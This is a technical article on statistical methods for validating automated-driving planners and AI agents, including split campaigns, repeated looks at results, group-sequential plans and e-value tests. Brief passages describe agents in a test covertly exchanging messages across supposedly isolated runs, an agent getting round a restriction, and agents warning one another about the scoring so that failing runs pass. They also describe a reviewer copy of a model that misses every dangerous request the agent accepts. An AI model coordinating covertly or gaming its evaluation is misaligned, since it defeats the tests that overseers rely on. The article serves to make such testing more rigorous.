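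The Klotz model has two limits that matter for split campaigns. It links each run only to the one before, so it would not capture the dependence among the 46 variants of a base scenario if the developer shuffled them through the campaign. It also keeps the same kind of dependence for the whole campaign, which excludes drift and repairs.

### Cutting long drives into clips

Most of a long drive is uneventful, so developers save computing time by cutting recorded drives into short clips and testing the planner on those. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a baseline of human driving from such clips in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*. They drew about 300,000 15-second clips from a large US study of ordinary drivers, sampling each driver in proportion to their driving time. They then added clips of crashes, each running from ten seconds before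 impact to five seconds after.

According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, the random clips cover about 31,000 of 33 million miles. Sampling roughly one mile in a thousand helps independence because few clips come from the same stretch of the same trip, but clips from one driver still share that driver's habits. Qian and colleagues dropped clips with an average speed of 5 mph or less, clips in which the nearest vehicle was too far away for reliable radar, and single-vehicle crashes. They kept 55,920 ordinary clips and 90 crashes. This selection suits their purpose of choosing a small set of cases for comparing automated cars with human drivers, but a failure probability measured on the same clips would not cover car parks or empty roads.

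Cutting a drive into clips also hides some failures. If a bad decision takes three seconds to become a collision, a bad decision in the last three seconds of a 15-second clip is scored as a success. If bad decisions are spread evenly over the clip, one failure in five is missed. The next clip does not catch it, because that clip starts from the recording, in which a human was driving and the planner's mistake never happened.

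The starting state can also make a planner look safer or less safe than it is, and counting more clips does not reduce this error. A planner that takes over from a tailgating human may fail because it starts with a gap it would never have chosen. A planner that tends to tailgate may start with a careful driver's safe gap, which helps it for 15 seconds.

Splitting a drive into clips also erases whatever the planner had stored. Suppose that in 5% of half-hour drives the car knocks against a kerb, which leaves a camera slightly out of line. In 4% of drives, a cyclist crosses in front of the car fifteen minutes after the point where the knock would occur. Neither event causes a failure by itself, but together they always do. If they are independent, the failure probability p is 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.002 per drive, which is twice the required bound. No 15-second clip can contain both events, so the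 planner would pass 4,603 clips, or even 4 million, without a failure.

Longer clips make the estimate more accurate only gradually. If the knock can come at any moment in the first fifteen minutes, a 20-minute clip cut at random from the drive contains both events a third of the time. The measured failure probability is then 0.00067, which looks acceptable. Only whole drives give the true figure, and a planner with that failure probability has about one chance in 10,000 of completing 4,603 whole drives without a failure.

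A bound on the failure rate per clip is also a much weaker claim than the same bound per drive. At 15 seconds each, 4,603 clips add up to 19 hours, or 38 half-hour drives. If a planner fails independently in one clip in a thousand, it fails in 11% of half-hour drives.

If whole drives take too much compute, the developer can run the planner over the whole route once, save its complete internal state at intervals, and start each clip from a saved state. Clips from the same drive then belong to one cluster. The developer can also run some moments both as clips and within the full drive, and compare the steering and braking commands. If the commands differ, the clip is missing information that the planner was using. Agreement on a few hundred ordinary moments is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, since the stored information may matter only in rare moments.

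Cutting a run this way can also hide failures of software agents. An agent clearing out old customer records may be told at the start that some of them are under legal hold, then delete those records two hundred steps later because the instruction has dropped out of its working context. A test that begins at step 190 with a summary that includes the instruction would not show this failure.

### What agents share

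All runs of an agent use the same model weights. If customers will get those weights too, this doesn't make the runs dependent, for the same reason that a fault in the planner's code doesn't. But if each customer writes its own instructions for the agent and the developer tests with only one set, the 4,600 runs sample the range of instructions only once, however varied the tasks are. The runs then support a claim only about customers who use that set.

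Shared weights do matter when a safety argument relies on one copy of a model to check another. If an agent accepts a dangerous request 3% of the time, and a reviewer independently misses 3% of those, the failure probability is 0.0009, just inside the bound. If the reviewer is a second copy of the agent and misses every dangerous request the agent accepts, the failure probability stays at 3%.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are easy to miscount. Kaur gives the example of the published safety documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The figures support a claim about prompts, but the documentation does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the rate per response, which is closer to what a user would experience, can't be calculated.

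Tools and files can carry effects from one run to the next. Suppose 41 runs use the same customer database, and the developer does not restore it between runs. The first agent wrongly deletes the protected records. The next 40 agents have no protected records left to delete, so the scoring script counts their runs as successes. The raw count is one failure in 41 runs, although every agent might have deleted the records if given a fresh copy of the database.

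Restoring everything before each run solves this problem, but if an agent keeps notes from task to task in real use, resetting those notes tests a different product. Failures that build up over weeks, such as an agent gradually treating an exception as the rule, would not appear. The developer can instead define a run as everything the agent does between two real resets, perhaps a month of simulated work. That run is much more expensive, and the claim has to be about month-long runs. Kaur similarly counts a hundred prompts as one trial when a human tester shapes each prompt by the last reply. A second trial has to start from scratch, with a new operator or random seed and no shared state.

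Agents that run in parallel may also affect one another directly. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test. If agents can share what they learn, one agent that finds a way round a restriction can cause failures in hundreds of runs, and one that warns the others about the scoring can make hundreds of runs pass that would have failed. Running agents in separate processes doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to block, or at least log, every channel that several agents can write to, including caches, package servers and shared drives. An easy check is to plant a unique marker in one run's workspace and search the others for it. If the marker turns up elsewhere, the runs that could have exchanged it count as one trial.

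## Repeated looks at the results and group-sequential plans

Even with independent runs and a complete count, a campaign can pass too many bad planners if the developer looks at the results before deciding whether to stop. Suppose the developer extends the 4,603-run test to 6,636 runs after one failure, and to 8,403 after a second. Each of the three tests would be valid at the 1% level on its own, but the planner now needs to pass only one of them.

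The planner passes at the second total, having missed the first, only if exactly one failure falls in the first 4,603 runs and none in the next 2,033. For a borderline planner, the probability of that is

4,603 × 0.001 × 0.999⁶⁶³⁵ ≈ 0.0060.

This raises the total probability of false acceptance from 1.0% to 1.6%, and the third total raises it to 2.05%. For a developer who keeps extending until five failures are allowed, at about 13,100 runs, the probability is 3.0%. A developer who extends without limit will eventually pass any borderline planner, though it may take an extremely large number of runs.

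This is optional stopping, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that it inflates the error even when the early results look good. The inflation is moderate in the planner's case, where a claimed confidence of 99% should be about 98%. It is much larger when the developer also discards the earlier results.

### Running the whole test again

If the developer restarts the 4,603-run test from zero after each failure, without changing anything, a borderline planner has a 9.6% chance of passing within ten attempts. Betschinske and colleagues write that a conventional test has to restart after each failure beyond the permitted number to keep its guarantee, and they expect the developer to modify the system first if the failure was severe enough. Restarting keeps the guarantee for each attempt taken alone, but if the planner is unchanged, it does not keep the error probability of the whole series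 within budget.

The developer can allow for retests by dividing the error budget among them in advance. With ten attempts at 0.1% each, every attempt needs 6,905 clean runs instead of 4,603. If nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the first can have half the budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1%. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, call this geometric spending and use it for online experiments with no planned end. For the planner, the first attempt needs 5,296 clean runs, and each later attempt needs 693 more than the one before.

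Retesting is still wasteful. If the planner fails once at run 3,000 and then completes 5,989 clean runs, the total is one failure in 8,989 runs, whereas a pooled test would have accepted one failure in 6,636. A plan that also counts the first attempt can do better with the same number of runs.

### Looks that can only fail the planner

If a test can stop early only to reject the safety claim, it needs no statistical adjustment for repeated looks at the results. For example, a test that allows one failure can stop at its second, just as the failure-free test can stop at its first.

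The developer can also give up before the result is certain, which clinical statisticians call stopping for futility. The investigators in SHINE, a stroke trial, planned for 1,400 patients and four interim looks. They stopped after the fourth look, with 1,151 patients enrolled, because intensive control of blood sugar was clearly not going to beat standard care. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) calls it a common misconception that looking for futility inflates the type I error. Such a look can only turn a possible pass into a failure, so it raises the chance of failing a safe system.

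A usual way to judge futility is *conditional power*, the probability of eventual success given the results so far. If the planner fails once in the first 1,000 runs of the 6,636-run test, which allows one failure, the remaining 5,636 runs must all be clean. The chance of that is 57% if p is 0.0001, 6% if p is 0.0005, and 0.4% if p equals the observed rate of one in a thousand. Trials typically stop when conditional power is below 10% or 20%, according to Ciolino and colleagues, but here the decision to stop depends almost entirely on which p the developer assumes.

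If the developer always stops after a failure in the first 1,000 runs, false acceptance drops from 1.00% to 0.87%, and a planner with p = 0.0001 passes 81% of the time instead of 86%. The developer could then shorten the test to 6,470 runs and keep false acceptance within 1%, but this would make the futility rule *binding*. If a manager overruled it and let the campaign continue, false acceptance would rise to 1.15%. SHINE's rules were non-binding so that the trial's overseers could consider other information. A developer who wants the same freedom should keep the test at its full length.

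### Stopping when the results settle

Many simulation teams stop when new runs no longer seem to teach them anything. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, turn this habit into an explicit rule for tests in *world models*, which are learned simulators that generate traffic and let it react to the planner. A campaign may stop when, over a recent window of runs,

- the share of required conditions that valid runs have covered has almost stopped growing,
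- hardly any new kinds of valid failure have appeared,
- the uncertainty interval for the failure probability is narrower than a chosen tolerance.

The share of runs spoiled by simulator errors must also stay below a limit, and every required condition must be tested. In a demonstration on a constructed pool of runs, a version of the rule based on coverage, new failure modes and simulator errors stopped after 66 runs.

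The rule sets no limit on false acceptance, and Cui and colleagues say that their evidence does not establish that a system is safe enough. The rule is for deciding when further simulation of a scenario family is no longer worth the money. A developer could easily mistake settled results for proof that the planner has passed. Even if those 66 runs had been random and free of failures, they would have supported the bound of 0.001 at only 6% confidence.

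The interval condition doesn't help as it stands, because a narrow interval can lie around an unacceptable value. The rule would first need a required bound. If the developer uses a 99% interval from zero to its upper limit and sets the tolerance at 0.001, the interval becomes narrow enough at the same totals as in the extended test, and the probability of false acceptance by the third total is again 2.05%. The interval would also have to allow for repeated looks.

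The other conditions also depend on the results. A window without new failure modes is more likely during a lucky stretch. The coverage score measures coverage of risk levels and failure modes, among other things, so it also depends on how the planner performs.

The choice of runs also affects what can be inferred about p. WM-Cov's selection method favours risky and varied runs, and 76 of the 100 runs it chose from the constructed pool were valid failures. This is useful for finding faults, but the proportion of failures among such runs can't be used to estimate p. An estimate of p also has to count every failure, including repeats of the same kind, which count only once towards diversity. The labels are uncertain too. When Cui and colleagues audited 141 of them, exact agreement was only 41%, mostly because of disputes about what counted as a duplicate, although the audit identified simulator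 errors perfectly.

A developer can keep the coverage conditions and still have an error guarantee if those conditions can extend a campaign but can't overturn a failure. The first 4,603 runs, drawn at random from the operational distribution, must all finish without a failure. If coverage is still growing, testing continues, and any failure in the additional runs fails the planner. Every planner that passes has therefore passed the ordinary test, so the probability of false acceptance can't exceed 1%, regardless of what ends the campaign.

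### How clinical trials divide the error budget

Trial investigators have a reason to stop early for success, because patients in the comparison group are missing out on a treatment that works. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how the probability of a false positive grows when investigators test the accumulating data at the usual 5% level each time. In Zhang's lecture notes, that probability for normally distributed data is 8.3% with two looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 32.0% with fifty; with unlimited looks, it is 100%.

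In 1974, Klim McPherson described the problem to doctors in a two-page note and gave the remedy. If each of ten tests uses a threshold of 1.07% instead of 5%, the overall error stays at 5%. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) say the remedy was adopted slowly partly because investigators in the 1970s kept their records on paper and seldom had the data ready in time for an interim look. For a simulation team, interim looks are too easy, because a dashboard can update the failure count every few seconds.

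A *group-sequential plan* fixes the number of looks in advance and gives each one a threshold, chosen so that a worthless treatment has at most a 5% chance of crossing any of them. Let Z be the distance between the observed result and the no-effect value, measured in standard errors, and let t be the share of the planned data collected so far. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out the two classic rules. Stuart Pocock's stops the trial when

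Z ≥ c,

with the same constant c at every look. The rule of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming stops it when

Z ≥ c / √t,

with a different constant, so that the hurdle is very high at first and comes down as data accumulate. For five equally spaced looks, c is about 2.41 in Pocock's rule and 2.04 in O'Brien and Fleming's. A third rule, named after John Haybittle and Richard Peto, demands a p-value of 0.001 at every interim look and leaves the final threshold at 0.05. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the p-value thresholds for five looks.

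| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 | 0.05 |

Pocock's rule makes it easiest to declare success early, but its final test is strict. O'Brien and Fleming's final threshold is close to the one for a trial without interim looks, and most trial statisticians came to prefer cautious rules of this kind. The Haybittle–Peto rule keeps the error rate only approximately to 5%. Its thresholds add up to 5.4%, so the error rate can't be higher than that.

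All three assume that the investigators know when the looks will happen. Gordon Lan and David DeMets removed much of that restriction in 1983 with *alpha spending*. The plan specifies a function α(t) that gives the part of the error budget available by the time a share t of the data is in, rising from zero at the start to the full budget at the end. At each look, the statistician chooses the threshold so that

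probability of crossing now, having not crossed before = α(t now) − α(t at the previous look).

The function takes the place of a timetable. In the example of Ciolino and colleagues, a look planned for the halfway point can take place at 53% if that is when the data are ready. Two common functions imitate the older rules. For a one-sided error budget α, they are

Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

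O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z / √t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that it exceeds with probability α/2. With a budget of 1%, the Pocock type makes 0.62% available by halfway and the O'Brien–Fleming type only 0.03%.

A Brazilian trial of a clot-removal procedure for strokes used a group-sequential plan. The investigators planned to enroll 690 patients and to look at the results at 25%, 50% and 75% of that number. At the first look, with 174 patients followed for 90 days, the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, and they stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had entered the trial, and including the later ones changed the estimated benefit very little. According to *Sequential Analysis*, the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine also had a group-sequential plan, with five analyses.

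### An exact plan for rare failures

The planner's developer can't copy the thresholds for Z directly, because they rely on a normal approximation that is inaccurate when failures are few. If the failure rate equals the required bound, 4,603 runs produce 4.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Zero failures is therefore 2.15 standard deviations below the average, which gives a p-value of 1.6% under the normal approximation. The exact p-value is 1.0%. With the normal approximation, the developer would require about 5,400 clean runs in a single test, 800 more than necessary.

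Another common version of the normal approximation makes it too easy to pass. It estimates the standard deviation from the observed failures, so a planner with no failures appears to have no uncertainty and passes after one run. A planner with one failure passes after about 3,330 runs, although a borderline planner has a 15% chance of having at most one failure in that many runs. The normal approximation works better in large tests. For 40,000 runs, where a borderline planner has 40 failures on average, the normal and exact calculations both allow 25 failures.

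The inflation figures for normal data are also a poor guide to counts. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* compares the two when the data are tested at the 5% level after every pair of observations. The probability of a false positive is 19.4% for normal data and 5.5% for binomial data after ten pairs, and 37.4% and 22.7% after a hundred. The first five looks cannot produce a false positive with binomial data, because even five results out of five in the same direction have a p-value above 5%. Similarly, the planner cannot pass the extended test within its first 4,602 runs, however often the developer looks at the results.

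Dividing the allowed probability of a false pass among the looks is valid without the normal approximation. Bax and colleagues explain that a borderline system's probability of passing at any look can't exceed the sum of its probabilities of passing at each one. This holds for every distribution and however closely the looks are related. Three looks at 1% each therefore give a borderline system at most a 3% chance of passing, and in the extended test the actual chance is 2.05%.

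Suppose the developer spends 0.5% at each of two looks. The first look accepts a clean record, so it needs 5,296 runs. The second allows one failure. If the developer treats it as a separate test at 0.5%, it needs 7,427 runs, but this counts some false acceptances twice. Planners with no failures by the second look have already passed at the first. The only new way to pass is to have one failure in the first 5,296 runs and none afterwards, so the second total n has to satisfy

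5,296 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.005.

The smallest such n is 6,963, which saves 464 runs. The complete plan is to accept after 5,296 clean runs, or after 6,963 runs with one failure, and to reject at the second failure. It falsely accepts a borderline planner 0.9997% of the time.

The table compares it with the alternatives. The averages are for a good planner (p = 0.0001) and assume that the developer stops as soon as the planner can no longer pass. All the figures are calculated.

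| Plan | False acceptance at p = 0.001 | Pass rate if p = 0.0005 | Pass rate if p = 0.0001 | Average runs if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: 6,636 runs, one failure allowed | 1.0% | 16% | 86% | 6,280 |
| Naive: 4,603 clean, or 6,636 with one failure | 1.6% | 18% | 87% | 5,010 |
| Exact: 5,296 clean, or 6,963 with one failure | 1.0% | 15% | 85% | 5,580 |
| Two separate attempts of 5,296 clean runs | 1.0% | 14% | 83% | 5,800 |

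The first look needs 693 more runs under the exact plan than under the naive one, and the second needs 327 more. For a good planner, this makes the average campaign 11% longer. But the exact plan keeps the error rate within its limit, and its average campaign is still about 700 runs shorter than the fixed test, with almost the same pass rates. Making two separate attempts is worse than the exact plan in every respect because it discards the runs from the first attempt.

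The budget need not be split evenly between looks. A developer who is confident of a clean record might spend 0.9% at the first look, which then needs only 4,709 runs, but a planner with one failure would have to wait until about 8,450 runs. O'Brien and Fleming's principle of spending almost nothing early makes little sense here, because spending just 0.03% on a clean record would delay the first look until after more than 8,000 runs, when the rest of the campaign would be over. There is also no point in a halfway look that could accept the planner, because after 3,482 of the 6,963 runs a borderline planner still has a 3.1% chance of a clean record, three times the whole budget. When failures are rare, the budget can only be spent in discrete amounts, which depend on the number of runs and failures.

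### The plan on a nightly schedule

In research on automated driving, "sequential" testing often means something other than a group-sequential plan. *Sequential Experimentation to Efficiently Test Automated Vehicles* (2017) draws on kriging, which interpolates between tested scenarios and can help choose the next one. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to validate driver assistance with Wald's sequential test, which can reach a decision after any event instead of at a few planned looks. Nightly simulation runs come in groups with a pause after each group, so a group-sequential plan suits them well.

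Suppose the developer freezes the planner, runs 1,000 new random scenarios every night, and accepts the planner as soon as the pooled results meet the 99% target. That takes five nights with no failures, seven with one failure in total, or nine with two. This rule falsely accepts a borderline planner 1.4% of the time. Waiting until the eighth night if there is one failure, and the tenth if there are two, reduces this to 0.96%. A good planner can still pass on the fifth morning, and a planner with one or two failures waits one night longer.

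The calculation assumes that the timing of the looks doesn't depend on the results. If the cluster is busy and completes only 700 runs one night, the developer can recalculate the remaining looks from the number of runs completed, as in alpha spending. But if a developer on the two-look plan checks the dashboard after 4,603 runs, takes the first look early whenever there have been no failures, and otherwise keeps to the plan, false acceptance rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. Clinical trials guard against this by giving the interim results to an independent board. A simulation team could similarly hide the failure count from whoever schedules the runs until a planned look is due.

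Late results are easier to overlook. Suppose reviewers examine every suspected collision for a day before entering it as a failure, while clean runs enter the count at once. On the fifth morning, the developer sees 5,000 runs but only the failures from the first four nights. A borderline planner then has a 1.8% chance of showing no failures, so this look alone exceeds the entire false-acceptance budget. Agent campaigns have the same problem when people have to judge ambiguous episodes. The look should wait until every run from the planned nights has an outcome. A stricter rule can also withdraw the pass if any run already in progress when the planner passed turns out to be a failure, which can only reduce false acceptance.

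Many teams rerun a fixed list of scenarios after every change, which is a good way to notice that something has broken. However, if the simulator is deterministic and the planner has not changed, the second night reproduces the first night's results. Five clean nights with a list of 1,000 scenarios then contain 1,000 independent runs instead of 5,000. A borderline planner has a 37% chance of passing, even if the developer originally drew the list at random from the operational distribution.

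The assumption most likely to fail is that p stays constant, since the usual reason for testing every night is that the planner changed during the day. No choice of thresholds can correct for that. An agent may also pass early, just before an update makes it worse. If a hosted agent has a failure probability of 0.0002 for the first 5,296 runs and its provider then installs a version with a failure probability of 0.003, there is a 35% chance that the agent has already passed. To use the plan, the developer has to keep one build unchanged for five to ten nights and test the daily builds separately.

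## Tests that stay valid whenever the campaign stops

A group-sequential plan protects the error budget only if the developer keeps to its schedule of looks. Some developers check the results every morning, may run out of money at any time, and would rather continue after an unlucky failure than start again. They need an *anytime-valid* test, which keeps its error guarantee no matter when testing stops. Most such tests build on the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald published in 1945.

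### Wald's likelihood ratio

Wald's test compares two specific failure probabilities. For the planner, one is the required bound, p0 = 0.001. The other is an alternative, p1, which the developer hopes the planner achieves, say 0.0002. After n runs with k failures, the *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable those results are under p1 than under p0:

LR = (p1 / p0)ᵏ × ((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

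The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.9998 / 0.999, or about 1.0008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. Testing continues until the ratio reaches one of two thresholds:

upper = (1 − β) / α, lower = β / (1 − α),

where β is the accepted probability of rejecting a planner whose failure probability is p1. *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to repeated answers from language models, gives the thresholds for α = 5% and β = 10% as 18 and about 0.105. With the planner's α of 1% and the same β, they are 90 and 0.101. The planner passes at 90 and fails at 0.101, so a second failure within roughly the first 1,160 runs ends the campaign. If p is exactly p0 or p1, no other test with the same two error probabilities needs fewer runs on average.

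Wald's thresholds are approximations, and an upper threshold of 90 can let false acceptance rise to 1/90, or 1.1%. Raising the threshold to 1/α, which is 100, keeps false acceptance within 1%. It also makes the lower threshold optional, so the developer can give up at any point without affecting the guarantee. The planner then passes after 5,754 runs without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,010 runs to that requirement.

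The error that α limits depends on which hypothesis the developer presumes true. *AgentAssay* uses Wald's sequential test to check whether an agent still succeeds in 90% of its trials. A fixed test would take 109 trials, while the sequential test averages about 52 if the agent still meets that rate. But *AgentAssay* presumes that the agent meets it, so α limits the chance of failing a good agent. The chance of passing an agent whose success rate has dropped to 80% depends on β, which is 10% in that example.

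### Both hypotheses on the safe side

Betschinske and colleagues examine a 2024 proposal by Almasri, Fan and Mudunuri to use Wald's test for driver-assistance systems. In the proposal, one hypothesis is that the average distance between failures equals the lowest acceptable value, and the other is that it equals a shorter, unacceptable value. The test therefore compares how well the results fit a barely acceptable system and a clearly bad one, so a slightly unacceptable system usually passes.

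Suppose the two hypotheses are p = 0.001 and p = 0.002, with a 1% probability for each error. A planner with p = 0.0012 doesn't meet the 0.001 requirement, but it would pass more than nine times in ten. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that both hypotheses have to be at least as strict as the requirement, as p = 0.001 and p = 0.0002 are. Any planner worse than 0.001 then fails more often than the borderline one, which lowers its likelihood ratio on average and makes it less likely to pass.

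However, the test can't shorten the minimum campaign. Betschinske and colleagues calculate from Wald's formulas that, at α = 1%, it could accept a system sooner than the failure-free test only if β were above about 92%, so most good systems would fail. Even this reduction would come only from the approximation in the thresholds, because any rule that accepts a system after fewer than 4,603 clean runs exceeds the error budget.

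Wald's test saves runs after a failure. Suppose the planner fails once, at run 4,000. A developer who restarts the failure-free test under geometric spending would need 5,989 more runs without a failure, for a total of 9,989. Wald's test keeps the first 4,000 runs and can accept the planner at run 7,765. Betschinske and colleagues also see this as the main advantage of sequential testing.

### Betting against the planner being unacceptable

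Wald's ratio belongs to a much wider class of measures, called *e-values*, for which the threshold of 100 works. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the results, whose average is at most 1 if the planner is unacceptable. It is easiest to understand as a gambler's capital.

The developer starts with a capital of 1 and, before each run, stakes about 80% of it on the planner not failing. A clean run adds 0.08% to the capital, and a failure takes the whole stake, leaving 20%. For a borderline planner, the average result of one bet is

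0.999 × 1.0008008 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 1.

The game is fair, so the capital averages 1 after any fixed number of runs. If the planner is worse than borderline, the developer loses on average. The two multipliers are the same as in Wald's ratio, so the capital equals the likelihood ratio.

A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can't be 100 or more with a probability above 1%. This is Markov's inequality, and *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) uses it to turn a single e-value into a test that rejects at 1/α. *Ville's inequality* extends the result to every look at once:

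probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the developer stops betting as soon as the capital reaches 100. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so the average final capital is still at most 1. Every successful campaign ends with at least 100, so at most one campaign in a hundred can succeed.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) checks this guarantee in software for certifying AI agents. It simulates 8,000 sequences of 500 missions by an agent that succeeds exactly 80% of the time, the borderline rate. For the worst of six betting fractions chosen in advance, the capital reached the threshold in 4.71% of the sequences, within the 5% error limit. The check does not cover rare failures.

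The chosen alternative determines the size of the stake. The table gives the total number of runs at which the planner passes, for a threshold of 100. The developer has to choose one column of the first row before testing. In the other rows, every column applies, and the developer can check the results after each run.

| Test | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 4,603 | 6,636 | 8,403 |
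| Bets with p1 = 0 | 4,603 | never | never |
| Bets with p1 = 0.0001 | 5,115 | 7,673 | 10,231 |
| Bets with p1 = 0.0002 | 5,754 | 7,765 | 9,777 |
| Bets with p1 = 0.0005 | 9,204 | 10,590 | 11,976 |

With an alternative failure rate of zero, the test bets all its capital on every run. Each clean run multiplies the capital by 1/0.999, which brings it to 100 at run 4,603. This is therefore the failure-free test, except that testers can check the results after any run without invalidating it. One failure reduces the capital to zero, and later clean runs cannot restore it. Tests with other alternatives need more clean runs because they bet only part of the capital, so that some remains after a failure.

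A poor choice of alternative makes the test take longer but does not weaken the guarantee. With an alternative of 0.0002, the capital tends to grow only if p is below about 0.0005. A planner with p = 0.0001 passes after about 7,200 runs on average, while one with p = 0.0005 makes almost no progress.

The developer can also divide the starting capital between two alternatives, because the average of two e-values is an e-value. With half on a failure rate of zero and half on a rate of 0.0002, the planner passes after 4,982 runs if none fail, or after 8,631 runs if one of them fails. The developer can change the stake during the campaign, as long as they set it before seeing the result of the next run.

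This flexibility requires more runs. With the same 1% budget, the exact two-look plan accepts a clean record 458 runs sooner than betting with an alternative of 0.0002, and a record with one failure 802 runs sooner. Bon (2024), in *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing"*, likewise notes that e-values need more extreme data than p-values to reject a hypothesis.

Tests that stay valid whenever the campaign stops are stricter partly because they allow for runs the developer may never do. If the campaign can't go beyond 10,000 runs, a borderline planner has only a 0.72% chance of passing, and the rest of the 1% covers passes that could happen later. A developer who knows the maximum in advance can use that remainder by choosing a group-sequential plan.

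### A bound for every morning

The same bets can produce a running upper bound on p. For each candidate bound q, the developer keeps a separate account for bets against p being q or more, with q/5 as the alternative. The bound on any morning is the lowest q such that its account and those of all higher candidates have reached 100. The successive bounds form a *confidence sequence*, and there is a 99% chance that they are all correct at once.

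After 2,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.0029, compared with 0.0023 for a test of exactly 2,000 runs chosen in advance. A failure on the next run would raise it to 0.0039. If no run fails, it falls to 0.001 at run 5,754. Because the confidence level covers all the bounds at once, the developer may quote the lowest one so far, which would be invalid with ordinary confidence bounds.

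The choice of confidence sequence matters when failures are rare. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop sampling answers from a model. Its sequence is based on Hoeffding's inequality, which gives no tighter a bound when p is small. Even if the results were checked only once, a Hoeffding bound would need about 2.3 million runs without a failure to bring the upper limit on p down to 0.001. The paper's formula also gives intervals that are slightly too narrow to hold for every number of answers at once.

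Anytime validity doesn't protect against a change in the system. In another check, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* drives a process over the threshold at mission 14 and then feeds it 340 consecutive failures, leaving almost none of the capital. By Ville's inequality, the crossing still counts as evidence about an agent with a constant success rate. But nobody should assume a constant rate after 340 failures in a row, so a developer ought to withdraw the claim. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues similarly warn that the main risk of their own certificates for agents is that people treat them as unconditional.

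### Deciding to run another segment

Most split campaigns have no schedule. A team runs a segment, sees a promising result and asks for money to run another. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) calls this *optional continuation* and shows that tests based on e-values generally keep their error guarantee when earlier results determine whether the next test is run.

Suppose the first segment has 3,000 runs and one failure. With an alternative of 0.0002, its e-value is 2.2. This is far short of 100, but the manager finds it promising enough to pay for more runs. A second segment of 3,000 clean runs has an e-value of 11.0, and a third of 2,000 clean runs has one of 5.0. The product of the three e-values is 121, so the planner passes after 8,000 runs.

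The multiplication is valid because, if the planner is unacceptable, each new segment is a fair or losing bet whatever has happened so far. The capital that the developer carries over from one segment to the next therefore can't rise on average. Not running a segment leaves the capital unchanged, which is the same as multiplying it by 1. P-values from separate segments can't be multiplied in this way.

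The developer has to set the stakes for each segment before it starts, but can base them on earlier segments. Suppose the developer instead chooses the alternative after seeing the results of a 3,000-run segment, using zero if it was clean and 0.0002 if it was not. For a borderline planner, the resulting measure averages 1.45 per segment. An e-value can average at most 1 for such a planner, so this measure isn't one, and multiplying several of them would pass bad planners too often. Leaving out a segment because it went badly has the same effect.

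Every segment also has to test the same presumption, that this planner's p is at least 0.001. If Tuesday's segment tests a new build, a large product is evidence only that at least one of the two builds is acceptable, and it doesn't show which.

Related runs need to share a single bet. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI models read price charts, bets on whole episodes because the questions within an episode depend on one another, and shuffling them wouldn't remove that dependence. In the campaign with 100 base scenarios and 46 variants of each, the developer can likewise make one bet per base scenario, on the share of its variants that fail. After 4,600 runs without a failure, the capital would have grown from 1 to at most 1.11.

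Late results are a problem for bets too. The developer should settle the bets in the order the generator drew the scenarios, and wait for any result still missing.

### Experiments with robot policies

Robot laboratories often have only 10 to 60 trials per policy (the learned program that controls the robot), because someone has to reset the scene after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents STEP, a sequential test for deciding which of two policies succeeds more often. The researcher fixes the maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP divides the error budget evenly over them.

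In one experiment, a robot tried to fold a towel 50 times with each of two versions of a policy, which succeeded in 56% and 92% of the trials. Applied to the recorded results, STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each version with a maximum of 50, and after 23 with a maximum of 500, so the maximum made little difference in this easy comparison. In a harder comparison, two policies placed a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, and none of the methods reached a decision.

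Setting a fixed maximum can reduce the number of runs needed. In a simulated comparison of two policies on three tasks, STEP, which has such a maximum, needed 392 runs per policy, compared with 554 for an anytime-valid method, 578 for an older sequential method based on a normal approximation, and 1,500 for a fixed-length test. In separate simulations, Snyder and colleagues applied a standard fixed-length test repeatedly as data accumulated, and its false-positive rate exceeded the 5% limit.

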